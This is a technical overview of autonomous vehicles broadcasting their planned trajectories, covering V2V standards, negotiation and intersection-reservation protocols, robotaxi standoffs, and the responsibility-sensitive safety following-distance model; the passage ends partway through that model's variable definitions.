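# Sharing planned trajectories between autonomous vehicles, and its limits under mechanical failure

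## How vehicles can tell each other what they will do

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is the exchange of short radio messages directly between nearby road vehicles, without a phone mast or central server. V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything", also includes traffic signals, other roadside equipment and devices that pedestrians or cyclists might carry. Engineers first pursued V2V as a way to warn human drivers of dangers out of sight. Autonomous vehicles could also use it to share their planned paths. An autonomous vehicle plans its path several seconds ahead, as positions at stated times, and continually revises it. If it broadcast this path, nearby cars would not have to predict it from the vehicle's movements, and would have less cause to brake, creep or reverse after a wrong prediction. However, a broadcast plan becomes false the moment a tyre bursts or the brakes fail. Broadcasting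 also does little about the cars, cyclists and pedestrians that have no radio.

### The radio link

*A Survey on Cooperative Architectures and Maneuvers for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Häfner, Bajpai and colleagues, 2021) traces research on the idea to the late 1990s. The industry now has two families of radio for it. The older one adapts Wi-Fi. It is based on the IEEE 802.11p standard, and its European version is called ITS-G5. The other comes from mobile telephony. In 2016 the body that writes the 4G and 5G specifications added a direct link between vehicles, called the "sidelink" or PC5, which does not go through a cell tower. Both families use spectrum around 5.9 GHz, where regulators in Europe and the United States have reserved channels for road traffic, and both have a range of a few hundred metres. A receiver built for one cannot decode the other, so two cars with radios may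 still be unable to exchange messages.

Senders broadcast most of these messages to every receiver in range, up to ten times a second, and each receiver's software selects what to use. *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a preparatory study by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), estimates the delay on the direct link at a few milliseconds. Sensing, computing and security checks at both ends add to this delay. A car at 100 km/h covers almost three metres in a tenth of a second, so the total delay matters for any manoeuvre that depends on exact timing.

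### From present position to planned path

The oldest messages are periodic broadcasts of a vehicle's current state. SAE International, an engineering body that sets many of the car industry's standards, standardised the American version, the Basic Safety Message, in 2006. ETSI followed in 2010 with the European version, the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). A CAM contains the sender's type and dimensions, and its position and motion at a stamped time.

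The current specification, ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026), sets a rate of one to ten messages a second. Within those limits, a car sends a new message when its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 metres or its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second since the last one. At a steady 100 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in about 0.14 seconds, so distance alone triggers five to seven messages a second, depending on how often the software checks. A car waiting at a red light sends one message a second. When the channel is congested, cars may have to send less often. Receivers do not forward the messages, so they reach only receivers within the sender's radio range.

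Two other kinds of message give a vehicle more information about its surroundings, but not about what other vehicles will do. Hazard warnings, which ETSI calls Decentralized Environmental Notification Messages, report events such as an accident, a stationary vehicle or a lane closed for road works. Collective perception messages, described in ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), list objects that the sender's sensors have detected, so a receiving car can locate a cyclist that a lorry hides from its cameras.

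Even with this information, a receiver still has to predict what another vehicle will do. ETSI attributes the difficulty to factors that can't be observed from outside the vehicle, namely its chosen route, its physical capabilities, and how hard its driver or software prefers to brake and accelerate. Road users compensate by driving more slowly and waiting for larger gaps, which makes traffic as a whole less efficient.

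Vehicles can use trajectory messages to tell each other part of what they will do. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a planned trajectory, which a vehicle intends to follow without cooperation from others, from a desired trajectory, which it would prefer but may be unable to follow. A car stuck behind a lorry has a planned trajectory that stays behind the lorry, and perhaps a desired one that pulls out into a lane where another car is approaching. Only the planned trajectory is a forecast, so neighbouring vehicles should not expect the car to follow the desired one until another vehicle has made room.

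Two messages carry planned trajectories. One is the Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Message from SAE International's standard J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). The other is ETSI's Manoeuvre Coordination Message. The 2024 study contains a fairly concrete design for it, close to one from the German research project IMAGinE. In the study's design, every vehicle's message includes its planned trajectory for about the next 30 seconds, which ETSI calls the reference trajectory. The sender may add requested trajectories, which need another vehicle's help, and alternative trajectories, which it would be ready to drive to help another vehicle.

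Each trajectory has a cost between −1 and 1. A positive cost on the reference trajectory means that the vehicle needs cooperation, a negative cost means that it is willing to cooperate, and zero means neither. A requested trajectory has a lower cost for its sender than the reference trajectory, and an alternative trajectory has a higher one, so the vehicles can compare the benefit of cooperating to one with the inconvenience to the other. The reference trajectories of all cooperating vehicles are also kept free of collisions, and ordinary traffic rules settle any conflict. A car therefore cannot broadcast a reference trajectory that depends on cooperation no other vehicle has agreed to. If a negotiation fails, each car continues on its existing reference trajectory.

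ETSI proposes to encode these trajectories relative to the lanes of the road instead of as a list of map coordinates. Lane changes are then explicit in the message, and errors in the sender's estimate of its sideways position affect the description less. However, both sender and receiver need some map of the lanes, and the two maps may not match.

### Four classes of cooperation

The field takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), also known as J3216. SAE distinguishes four classes of cooperation, which can all be illustrated with a motorway junction. One car is coming down the slip road to join the motorway while another approaches in the nearest lane. At their present speeds, they will reach the end of the slip road at the same time.

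In status sharing, the joining car broadcasts its position and speed, and perhaps what its sensors detect around it. *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in the glossary of the European project FAME that follows SAE's definitions, summarises this class as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The software of the car already on the motorway must still work out whether the joining car will speed up and enter ahead of it or slow down and enter behind.

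With intent sharing, a vehicle also broadcasts its planned trajectory. A car joining a motorway might broadcast that in four seconds it will be in the nearest lane, travelling at 90 km/h, a little ahead of a car already on the motorway. The second car may slow down, change lane or do nothing. Under the definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), receivers have no duty to act on a shared intent, and every vehicle must keep driving competently whatever the others do. An indicator light is a crude form of intent sharing that shows a direction but no time or place, and other traffic can block it from view.

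Cooperation becomes agreement seeking when the joining car proposes what another vehicle should do. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) distinguishes "What I plan to do" from "What I want you to do". *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for agreement seeking, built on the SAE and ETSI principles. It uses a lane change as its example and notes that the same logic applies to merging.

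Before any negotiation, both cars broadcast Intent messages with their planned trajectories at least once a second. When the joining car's software calculates that the car could enter safely if the motorway car made room, it starts sending a Request every 100 milliseconds. The motorway car can accept with a Response, also repeated every 100 milliseconds, or refuse by broadcasting its next Intent message with its plan unchanged. If no answer arrives within half a second of the trigger, the joining car gives up. Once it receives a Response, it switches to sending Confirmation messages, the motorway car replies with Status messages, and the two carry out the manoeuvre.

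In the protocol's simulations, the cooperating car slows at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its new speed. This mild deceleration opens about nine metres more space over five seconds than if the car had kept its original speed. The whole exchange must finish within eight seconds, which allows five for the planned manoeuvre and three as a margin.

In prescriptive cooperation, a roadside computer at the junction might, for example, instruct the motorway car to slow down and the joining car to move into the gap. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes such a merge, in which the cars support the roadside system by sending each other status or agreement messages. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) names road authorities and vehicle fleet operators as examples of who may give such instructions. Prescriptive cooperation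 relies on a prior understanding that the receiver will obey. ETSI is more cautious and says that the receiving vehicle should first check even a prescriptive message, and can then accept it or not.

Under SAE International's taxonomy, a vehicle may fail to do even what it agreed to do, and the others must be able to cope. SAE also states that nothing in the taxonomy should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. The taxonomy therefore treats messages as an addition to safe driving, and its classes do not guarantee enough for cars to depend on broadcast plans.

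### Predictability

How much more depends on how predictable the vehicles are. A vehicle's predictability is the closeness with which its later positions match what others expected, and stating it takes two numbers, a distance and a time. Suppose that at this moment the surrounding vehicles expect a car to be at position e(t) after t seconds, and that it will in fact be at x(t). The car is predictable to within ε metres over T seconds if

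|x(t) − e(t)| ≤ ε for every t from 0 to T.

A bound on prediction error means very little without the time T over which it holds, because the same car may be predictable to within half a metre over one second but only to within ten metres over five. T need not equal the planning horizon, which is how many seconds ahead a broadcast trajectory reaches. For example, a plan may extend 30 seconds ahead but be reliable for only three.

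The error has two possible origins. Let p(t) be the plan the car holds at this moment. Then

|x(t) − e(t)| ≤ |p(t) − e(t)| + |x(t) − p(t)|.

The first term on the right measures how far the others' expectation is from the car's actual plan, and the second measures how far the car departs from that plan. The total is guaranteed to be small only if both terms are small, so the others have to know the plan and the car has to keep to it.

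In the merging example, a neighbour that assumed constant speed would be wrong about the gently slowing vehicle's position by nine metres after five seconds, roughly two car lengths, although nothing had gone wrong with either vehicle. A broadcast plan removes most of that error, but not all of it. Plans become outdated between messages, and ETSI warns that a sender that misjudges its own position may broadcast a manoeuvre in the wrong lane.

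For the other condition, suppose a car travelling at 54 km/h broadcasts a plan to brake at 3 metres per second squared and stop at a junction. It should stop after five seconds, having travelled 37.5 metres. If the brakes fail completely and the car keeps its speed, it will travel 75 metres in that time. Its neighbours' predictions will be wrong by 37.5 metres even though they knew the plan exactly. A better radio or a longer planning horizon would not have helped them, though a prompt message that the brakes had failed might have. A car also departs from its plan when it swerves round a pothole or stops for a child, but it can then broadcast a new plan that it is able to follow, so the error lasts only until the new message arrives.

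### Where the standards stand

Industry roadmaps divide these functions into numbered stages called "days". Häfner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Day 1 covers basic warnings, which were already in use, and Day 2 covers the sharing of detected objects. Vehicles share and coordinate their intentions only from Day 3 onward.

Standards for sharing planned manoeuvres exist only in part. SAE International issued the first edition of J3186 in March 2023. It covers communication between vehicles, and its requirements are meant to lead to new entries in J2735, the standard that defines the Basic Safety Message. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues point out that intent sharing is optional in J3186, so manufacturers do not have to make their cars routinely broadcast their plans. Under J3186, a car can describe a manoeuvre by claiming a box-shaped patch of road fixed by position, by claiming a patch bounded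 by one or two other vehicles, or by giving a trajectory. ETSI's study describes manoeuvres by trajectory alone and leaves the difference for later harmonisation.

Standardisation in Europe has been slow. ETSI was already working on a manoeuvre coordination service in 2019, when *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving* (Correa, Alms and colleagues) proposed adding roadside support to it. The April 2024 study was meant to prepare a full technical specification, TS 103 561, which had reached draft version 0.0.9 in January 2025. *When Cooperation Should End*, a June 2026 paper on cancelling agreed manoeuvres, still cites that draft.

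Trials have gone ahead without a finished text. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026), in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, built the draft messages into a prototype with an automated motorway driving system. On a proving ground, the prototype received a message that a neighbouring vehicle intended to cut in, slowed to open a gap and let it merge. The tests show that the exchange works in real time between two cooperating vehicles, but they don't show that it works in dense traffic.

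In Europe, the published method for sharing a plan is limited and uses the cooperative awareness message (CAM). ETSI's May 2026 version lets vehicles include an optional "path prediction", which a car should fill in only when conditions permit a prediction. ETSI recommends including it every 950 milliseconds, or sooner if the path has changed in a way that could be critical. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues treat this as a form of intent sharing, but a predicted path is not necessarily a trajectory. ETSI's data dictionary describes it as up to 16 points, with optional travel times between them. Without those times, a receiver has the car's predicted route but cannot calculate whether two cars whose paths cross will reach the crossing point at the same time.

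## The case for broadcasting planned trajectories

The argument for having every automated car broadcast where it will be, and when, starts with two of them meeting where only one can pass. Each car's software has to predict what the other will do, but car B's move depends on what its software predicts car A will do, and A's best move depends on B's. Human drivers settle this with a nod, a wave or a flash of the headlights. Automated cars have little to go on except each other's movements. If one creeps forward half a metre, the other's software must work out whether it is about to drive on, needs a better view or was just slow to stop.

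Advocates of broadcasting argue that vehicles do much of their reversing, creeping and sudden braking in place of sending a message, which would work better. A car needs a second or more to show its intention by creeping forward, and it may have to back up if the other car has crept forward too. A broadcast trajectory arrives within a fraction of a second and gives the car's planned positions and times. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues consider this a more accurate basis for decisions than a prediction from position and speed. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) makes the broader claim that automated vehicles can drive independently but reach their full potential only when they cooperate.

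### Standoffs between robotaxis

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, now meet often enough to provide examples. In the best documented one, on 6 December 2025, two cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco and a third could not get past. In the statement printed in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo attributed the "minor contact at low speed" to a multi-point turn. In a fuller version that Zhou (2025) obtained by email for *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, Waymo added that the street was congested, both cars were empty, and its roadside staff drove them back to the depot manually.

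The operator has confirmed that much but did not explain why the cars touched, and the TikTok clip of the incident shows only the aftermath. One car's software may have mispredicted the other's next movement, or it may have misjudged the last few centimetres between them, an error that a shared plan would not have corrected. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University told Zhou that the incident exposes a weakness in how automated vehicles deal with one another, since each acts independently to stay safe. This is his interpretation of the clip and does not establish why the cars touched.

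The evidence for the other incidents is weaker. A second TikTok clip shows two Waymos head to head on a San Francisco side street with room for one car, repeatedly trying to edge past each other. *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, published on the website of the British taxi firm DM Airport Transfers, relies entirely on the clip. In May 2026 a woman posted a video of two Waymos that stood still at a traffic light, one of which then reversed towards another car. According to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, she waited behind them for 50 minutes before calling the police. Waymo had not commented. The video doesn't show why the cars stopped or why one backed up, and it is as consistent with a software fault as with a failed prediction.

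In October 2026 pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to the person filming, cited in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, drove forward and backed up again, without breaking the deadlock. The cars could not negotiate across companies. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, suggests that engineers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and that robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

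This case fits the argument best, because the Cybercab's repeated reversing looks like a series of wrong guesses about the Waymo. A video shows only where the cars were, though, so checking this would require the companies' logs of what the software had predicted. The case also shows the need for a common standard. Two Waymos could in principle exchange plans over their operator's own network, but a Waymo and a Cybercab would need a format that both companies had adopted.

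Some jams between robotaxis have little to do with intentions. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane in November 2026 and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos. A broadcast plan might have warned the Cybercab, but the plan itself was at fault. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped in junctions with dark traffic signals. The company later explained that a spike in its cars' requests for human confirmation had created a backlog, which delayed the answers. Those cars were waiting for remote workers, not for information about each other's plans. Smith, however, sees a coordination problem in the photographs in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, where some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which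 is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

The December 2025 collision calls for a distinction between reversing that shared plans can make foreseeable and reversing that they might prevent. A car turning round in a street narrower than its turning circle has to reverse, whatever other cars broadcast. On a dead-end street, its only alternative is to back out along the whole length. If it shares its plan, a neighbour can stop short and leave the space free, and an approaching car can wait at the corner. A multi-point turn may well take 20 or 30 seconds, so a car that broadcasts only the next five seconds shares the current leg of the turn but not the reversing leg that follows. In the head-to-head meeting, by contrast, neither car needed to reverse until both were in the narrow part, and shared plans might prevent that kind of reversing altogether.

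### A street one car wide

A simple case shows how much broadcasting helps. A 60 m stretch of street is wide enough for only one car. Cars A and B approach from opposite ends at 5 m/s, so each needs 12 seconds to cross. A reaches its end at 0 s and B reaches the other at 1 s.

Without messages, the outcome depends on each car's prediction of what the other will do. If each predicts that the other will wait, both enter. When B enters at 1 s, A is 5 m in. The remaining 55 m between them shrinks by 10 m every second, so they are nose to nose at 6.5 s, or a little later if they brake gently. A has then covered 32.5 m and B 27.5 m. If B immediately reverses at 2.5 m/s with A following, B is back at its own end 11 seconds later, and A leaves the stretch at 17.5 s. B then sets off again and gets through at 29.5 s.

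That outcome is bad, but it could be worse. If both cars reverse, or both stand still because each predicts that the other will reverse, they have to guess again in the middle of the street, as apparently happened in Austin. If each car instead predicts that the other will go first, both wait at the ends of the empty street. Eventually one tries to enter, quite possibly at the same moment as the other, particularly if both run the same software with the same time limit on waiting.

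Now suppose that both cars share their planned trajectories. A's occupies the stretch from 0 to 12 s, and B's from 1 to 13 s. Before either enters, the software in each can calculate that they would meet at 6.5 s, 32.5 m from A's end, but the two messages don't determine which car should give way. Both may change their plans and wait. Each then receives a plan in which the other is waiting, concludes that the street is free and changes its plan back. Or both may keep their plans because each expects the other to change. A cautious design would keep both cars out of the stretch while their plans conflict, so that neither ever has to reverse, but it could leave them facing each other at opposite ends of an empty street.

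The two cars also need a priority rule. For example, the car with the earlier broadcast arrival time goes first, and ties go to the car with the lower identification number. A crosses from 0 to 12 s, while B waits from 1 to 12 s and gets through at 24 s. Neither car reverses, and both finish 5.5 seconds sooner than in the lucky version above. If B receives A's plan while it is still 50 m short of the stretch, it has 21 seconds to cover that distance and can approach at an average of 2.4 m/s instead of stopping.

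Most of this gain comes from the rule, and drivers have followed such rules without radios for a century. At an all-way stop, for example, cars go in order of arrival. The broadcast's smaller contribution is that both computers apply the rule to the same numbers. A and B arrive only one second apart, equivalent to 5 m of road. If each judged the order with its own sensors from 60 m away, perhaps around a bend, each could easily conclude that it would arrive first, and both would enter.

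However, if A's message never arrives, B has no conflicting plan to compare with its own, so the rule doesn't require it to wait, and its sensors may not detect A in time. Protocol designers have therefore added replies to confirm that another car has received and accepted the plan.

### Request, response and confirmation

In *CVIP*, a protocol from BMW, the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich, Häfner, Jiru and colleagues call negotiation by plan-sharing alone "implicit". A car proposes something and has to infer from the others' next broadcasts whether they accepted it or just happened to change course. The researchers expect this uncertainty to make automated cars very conservative. They also object that constantly broadcasting trajectories uses a lot of radio capacity when no manoeuvre is in prospect. Their own protocol uses explicit negotiation,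 and a car with nothing to negotiate sends only its ordinary position messages.

In the narrow street, A sends a request a few seconds before arriving. It lists one action for each car, with a start time and a duration. A crosses, and B stays out of the stretch for the same 12 seconds. B's software checks whether B can do this, then responds by marking the actions as planned, returning an error or proposing different values, such as a later start. If B proposes changes, A sends a revised request, and the exchange repeats until neither car proposes further changes. A then confirms by broadcasting the agreed actions, and B acknowledges by repeating them. A enters only after this acknowledgement. During the manoeuvre, each car reports when its own action is in progress, finished or cancelled. Neither car may change the status of the other's action, so one car's mistaken assumption about the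 other cannot make their records differ.

Radio messages can get lost. If B doesn't respond, A resends its request a set number of times and then treats B as uncooperative. If acknowledgements are still missing after several attempts, the cars cancel the manoeuvre. Either car can also abort at any point if its own safety is at risk. In each case the cars go back to driving without an agreement, with no worse information than they had before. Häfner and colleagues tested the exchange in simulation with stationary vehicles that accepted every proposal. This tested the messaging but left open the harder question of whether a company's software would accept a reasonable request from a competitor's car.

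Cars that negotiate still need the priority rule, because two cars may send each other competing requests at the same moment. Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019) base their protocol on priority in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*. Ordinary traffic rules, written as a table for each lane, determine which approaches a car must yield to for each manoeuvre. A car that wants to go first must get permission from every vehicle with higher priority. A vehicle that grants permission gives its priority to the requesting car and may not enter until that car has left.

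Casimiro and colleagues removed the timer that an earlier version of the protocol attached to each permission, because a permission could expire too early. If B allowed A into the narrow street for 12 seconds and A stopped halfway for a child, B would treat the street as free when the timer ran out, and enter. In the revised protocol, the permission lasts until A sends a release message. Because a lost release message would block the street for good, B also calculates from A's reported position whether A has left. Their preliminary simulations of left turns across a priority road, with lost messages and noisy sensors, showed fewer dangerous situations and collisions. They recommend combining negotiation with separate software that estimates risk from sensor data.

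### Reserving space at a junction

Pairwise negotiation becomes laborious at a busy junction, where a single car may need agreement from a dozen others. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) replaces it with a reservation system. Each junction has a computer, called an intersection manager, that grants or refuses reservations. An approaching car requests one by sending its expected arrival time and speed, its intended direction, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. It may not enter without a confirmed reservation.

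The manager divides the surface of the junction into a grid of n × n tiles. When a request arrives, it simulates the car's crossing in small time steps. At each step it checks whether another car has already reserved any of the tiles the car would cover at that moment. It rejects the crossing if it finds any clash. Otherwise it reserves those tiles for those moments and replies with a confirmation that contains the exit lane and the acceleration the car must follow. It tries at most two versions of each crossing, one in which the car accelerates as hard as it can to its top speed and, if that fails, one at constant speed. It will not grant a constant-speed crossing to a car that would arrive at 10 m/s or less, because the car would occupy the junction for too long.

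The narrow street shows why the manager simulates the whole crossing. At 1 s the tiles at B's end are empty, so a check of those alone would let B in. The simulation shows that about 5.5 seconds later B would need tiles that A has reserved, so the manager refuses. B can then ask for a crossing that begins after A has gone.

Dresner and Stone call their basic policy "first come, first served" because each request must fit around the tiles that earlier ones have reserved. In early simulations, the policy itself caused jams. Cars at the back of a queue, whose software predicted that they would soon speed up, reserved tiles that the car at the front needed. The front car could not move, so the cars behind it had to cancel their reservations and try again. To fix this, Dresner and Stone had the manager estimate each car's distance from the junction by multiplying its arrival speed by the time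 left until arrival. After refusing a car, the manager turns away requests from cars further back in the same lane until one from that lane succeeds. The refused car must also wait half a second or half the time left until its arrival, whichever is shorter, before asking again. A poor allocation rule can therefore leave cars stuck even when the manager knows every plan.

Reservations need margins because no car arrives exactly on schedule. A margin in time works better than a fixed margin on all sides of every car, which would be safe but would make cars on parallel paths needlessly block each other. The manager keeps each tile free for a short interval before and after the car is due, so the protected area stretches along the direction of travel and grows with speed. Dresner and Stone add a thin fixed margin for small sideways errors, which the time margin doesn't cover. Tiles at the edge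 of the junction get a longer interval, because a fast car might otherwise leave directly behind a slow one and be unable to stop in time.

If all cars comply, they cannot collide. Two colliding cars would have to be on the same tile at the same moment, but the manager never reserves a tile for two cars at once, no car enters without a reservation, and each car stays on its reserved tiles, within the margins. Lost messages can cause delays but not collisions, because a car that has received no confirmation does not enter. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, cars lost far less time under this system than at traffic lights or stop signs.

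The weak premise is that each car stays on its tiles. Dresner and Stone promise no collisions "excepting for gross vehicle malfunction" or extraordinary circumstances. The manager saves time by letting cars pass so close to one another that ordinary collision-avoidance software would brake, so cars inside the junction cannot respond to their sensors in the normal way and must rely on the schedule. In the narrow street, a car can use the other's broadcast as extra information and still stop if its cameras show something different, whereas cars at a junction run by reservations depend partly on the broadcast plans to stay apart.

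### The Berkeley argument that cars need connections to be safe

The standoffs wasted time and were awkward, but they did little damage. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2020) goes further, arguing that an automated car with no radio link to other vehicles or the roadside cannot guarantee safety, even with perfect sensors. The researchers accept that automation could eliminate crashes caused by drunk, distracted or reckless driving, which are about half of the total by the estimate they cite. The rest include crashes in which no driver did anything obviously wrong but someone lacked information.

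Their first example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. Cars queuing to turn left from the opposite direction hide the lane beyond them, so the automated car and an oncoming driver cannot see each other until the driver is 12 m from the point where their paths cross. The driver takes ρ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a. With speed v and sight distance d, the driver can stop in time only if

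v² ≤ 2a(d − vρ).

With braking at 4 m/s² and a very quick reaction time of 0.7 seconds, this holds only up to about 27 km/h, well below normal traffic speeds. Human drivers often creep out to look round the queue. Shetty and colleagues point out that most traffic laws forbid drivers from entering a junction unless they are sure they can clear it.

They then drop the demand for a guarantee and allow the car the same crash risk as at the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this kind. The car does not know how busy the hidden lane is, so it must watch the traffic until it can be confident that the lane is quiet enough. They calculate that it would have to see no oncoming car for 443 seconds. This figure is less solid than the braking limit. They assume that the car arrives knowing nothing about the junction, while a robotaxi fleet that drives through every day would have records.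 They also allow only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of wrongly judging the lane quiet. With a one-in-twenty chance, the wait falls to about 145 seconds, still far too long for a driver at a green light.

Yu and several of the same colleagues had already analysed a real crash of this kind in *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (2018). In March 2017, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber Volvo entered a junction on a yellow light at 38 mph (61 km/h), and a Honda turning left drove into it. Stopped traffic hid the cars from each other until the Volvo was about 3 m from the stop line, too late for it to stop, since it needed about 15 m. Each car could either slow down in case another was coming or continue and risk a collision. If both cars had carried radios, a position message would have alerted the Honda's driver to the Volvo, and the Volvo's planned trajectory would also have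 shown that it was not going to stop for the yellow light.

Shetty and colleagues' second example, red-light running, needs a different remedy. At a junction in North Bethesda, Maryland, detectors on one approach recorded an average of 1.91 violations between 12:00 and 12:15 pm, or roughly one for every three times the light turned red. Drivers who run red lights do not give advance warning, so they propose that roadside equipment should detect these drivers and warn everyone else. The examples of hidden cars and red-light running therefore support connecting vehicles and junctions, but give only limited support for broadcasting plans.

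The third example, merging onto a motorway, bears directly on planned trajectories. An automated car on the slip road has to fit into a gap between a leading car and a following car. In the worst case, the leader brakes to a stop just as the follower accelerates. The safe gap is then the distance the merging car needs behind the leader, plus the distance the follower needs behind the merging car, plus the merging car's length. Using recorded rush-hour traffic on the US-101 freeway, Shetty and colleagues found that this gap was 76 to 94 m, while the gaps drivers merged into averaged 27 to 43 m. Even if only the leader brakes, the safe gap is 41 to 52 m. A car that merged only when safety was guaranteed would therefore hardly ever merge. If the cars could agree by radio, the merging car would no longer need to predict the follower's behaviour.

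Much of the shortfall, though, comes from the paper's assumption that a human drives the following car and takes 2.5 seconds to react, while the automated car takes 0.83 seconds. If the follower also reacts in 0.83 seconds and all three cars travel at the same speed, the same formulas give a worst-case gap of about 28 to 36 m, close to the gaps that drivers already use. Once the follower has agreed not to accelerate, about 20 to 26 m is enough. Agreement between automated cars therefore saves about 8 to 10 m of road per merge, which is useful in dense traffic but far from the difference between a safe merge and an unsafe one. The large shortfall arises with human followers, who have no computed trajectory to broadcast.

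## The case for vehicles that stay safe without messages

The opposing argument is that an automated car has to be safe without messages because it shares the street with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who broadcast nothing. If it is safe beside them, it can also avoid hitting another automated car whose plan it has not received. Its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough to deploy, can then rest on the sensors, the brakes, the software and the distance it keeps, all of which its maker can test. A car that needed messages to be safe would also depend on other companies' radios, which may be broken, incompatible or missing.

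Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, made a version of this argument in a 2013 blog post, *V2V vs. the paths to a successful networked technology (Part 1)*. A collision-warning sensor helps the first person who buys one, while a V2V radio is useless until other cars nearby have one too. With 2.5 million equipped cars in the United States, only about one in a hundred of the cars a driver met could reply. Templeton accepted that sensors cannot detect a red-light runner behind a blind corner, but he preferred a camera at the junction that turns every signal red. That would protect all drivers there from the first day, with or without a radio.

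The argument is strong on preventing collisions but weaker on saving time and road space. A car that knows less about its neighbours has to keep further away from them or wait longer, and most of the dispute is about how much extra road and time this takes.

### What robotaxis drive by

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists its cars' inputs as cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and detailed maps prepared in advance. Separate onboard software checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision. The paper does not list radio messages from other vehicles as an input, but it does not rule out using them.

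Waymo's cars share data within the fleet. Waymo promised in *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) to share every car's miles with all the others, so the software learns between trips. The company also updates the fleet's maps continuously. Neither kind of sharing gives one car another's planned trajectory, and the company's accounts don't make clear whether its cars exchange such plans.

Waymo was also slow to signal intentions to people. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that some competitors were testing text displays and flashing lights while Waymo concentrated on preparing its software for unpredictable pedestrians. Waymo (2023) later introduced outside audio alerts, for example to tell pedestrians that they are standing in the car's intended path. The alerts make the car easier to predict, but it still has to be safe around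 a pedestrian who does not hear them.

Other companies share this preference. The *Automated Vehicle Standing Advisory Committee Cross Industry Report* (2021) from ITS America, a transport industry association, summarised discussions between developers and state officials. Developers were designing automated vehicles for existing roads, and the association concluded that public money should go first to improvements that also help human drivers.

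### Planning around several possible futures

Without declared plans, a car has to predict what other road users will do. Its sensors track each one nearby, and a trained model produces several possible paths for each over the next few seconds, usually with probabilities. A cyclist near a junction might go straight on, turn or stop. The planning software compares the car's own possible paths with all the predicted ones, including the unlikely ones, and repeats the process several times a second.

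Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a side road at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and another car is waiting there to pull out. The model gives a 95 per cent chance that the car will keep waiting and a 5 per cent chance that it will pull out. If the robotaxi takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 17.5 m to stop. Until it is that close, it can drive on and still stop comfortably if the other car pulls out. Nearer than that, it would have to brake harder. At 8 m/s² it needs about 11 m, so over the last 11 m it cannot stop in time if the other car pulls out.

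The robotaxi could shrink that exposed stretch to about 4 m by slowing to 5 m/s, but it would then have to drive that slowly past every side road in the city. So at some point the software has to assume that a driver who has waited this long will not pull out in front of it. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop for a child who darted out on an electric bike, and would block the street. No human drives that slowly, because society accepts some risk so that people can get around. The car therefore prepares for the worst *reasonable* behaviour, which somebody has to define.

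### The following-distance formula

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), expresses such assumptions mathematically in a model called responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

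RSS formalises five rules of ordinary driving. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others have not given. It should be careful where its view is limited, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)² / (2b) − v² / (2B)

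Here

- d is the smallest safe gap, from the follower's front to the leader's rear (if the result is negative, d is zero);
- u is the follower's speed and v is the leader's;
- ρ is the follower's response time, in seconds;
- a is the hardest the follower might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least braking that the follower will then apply;
- B is the hardest braking expected from the leader.

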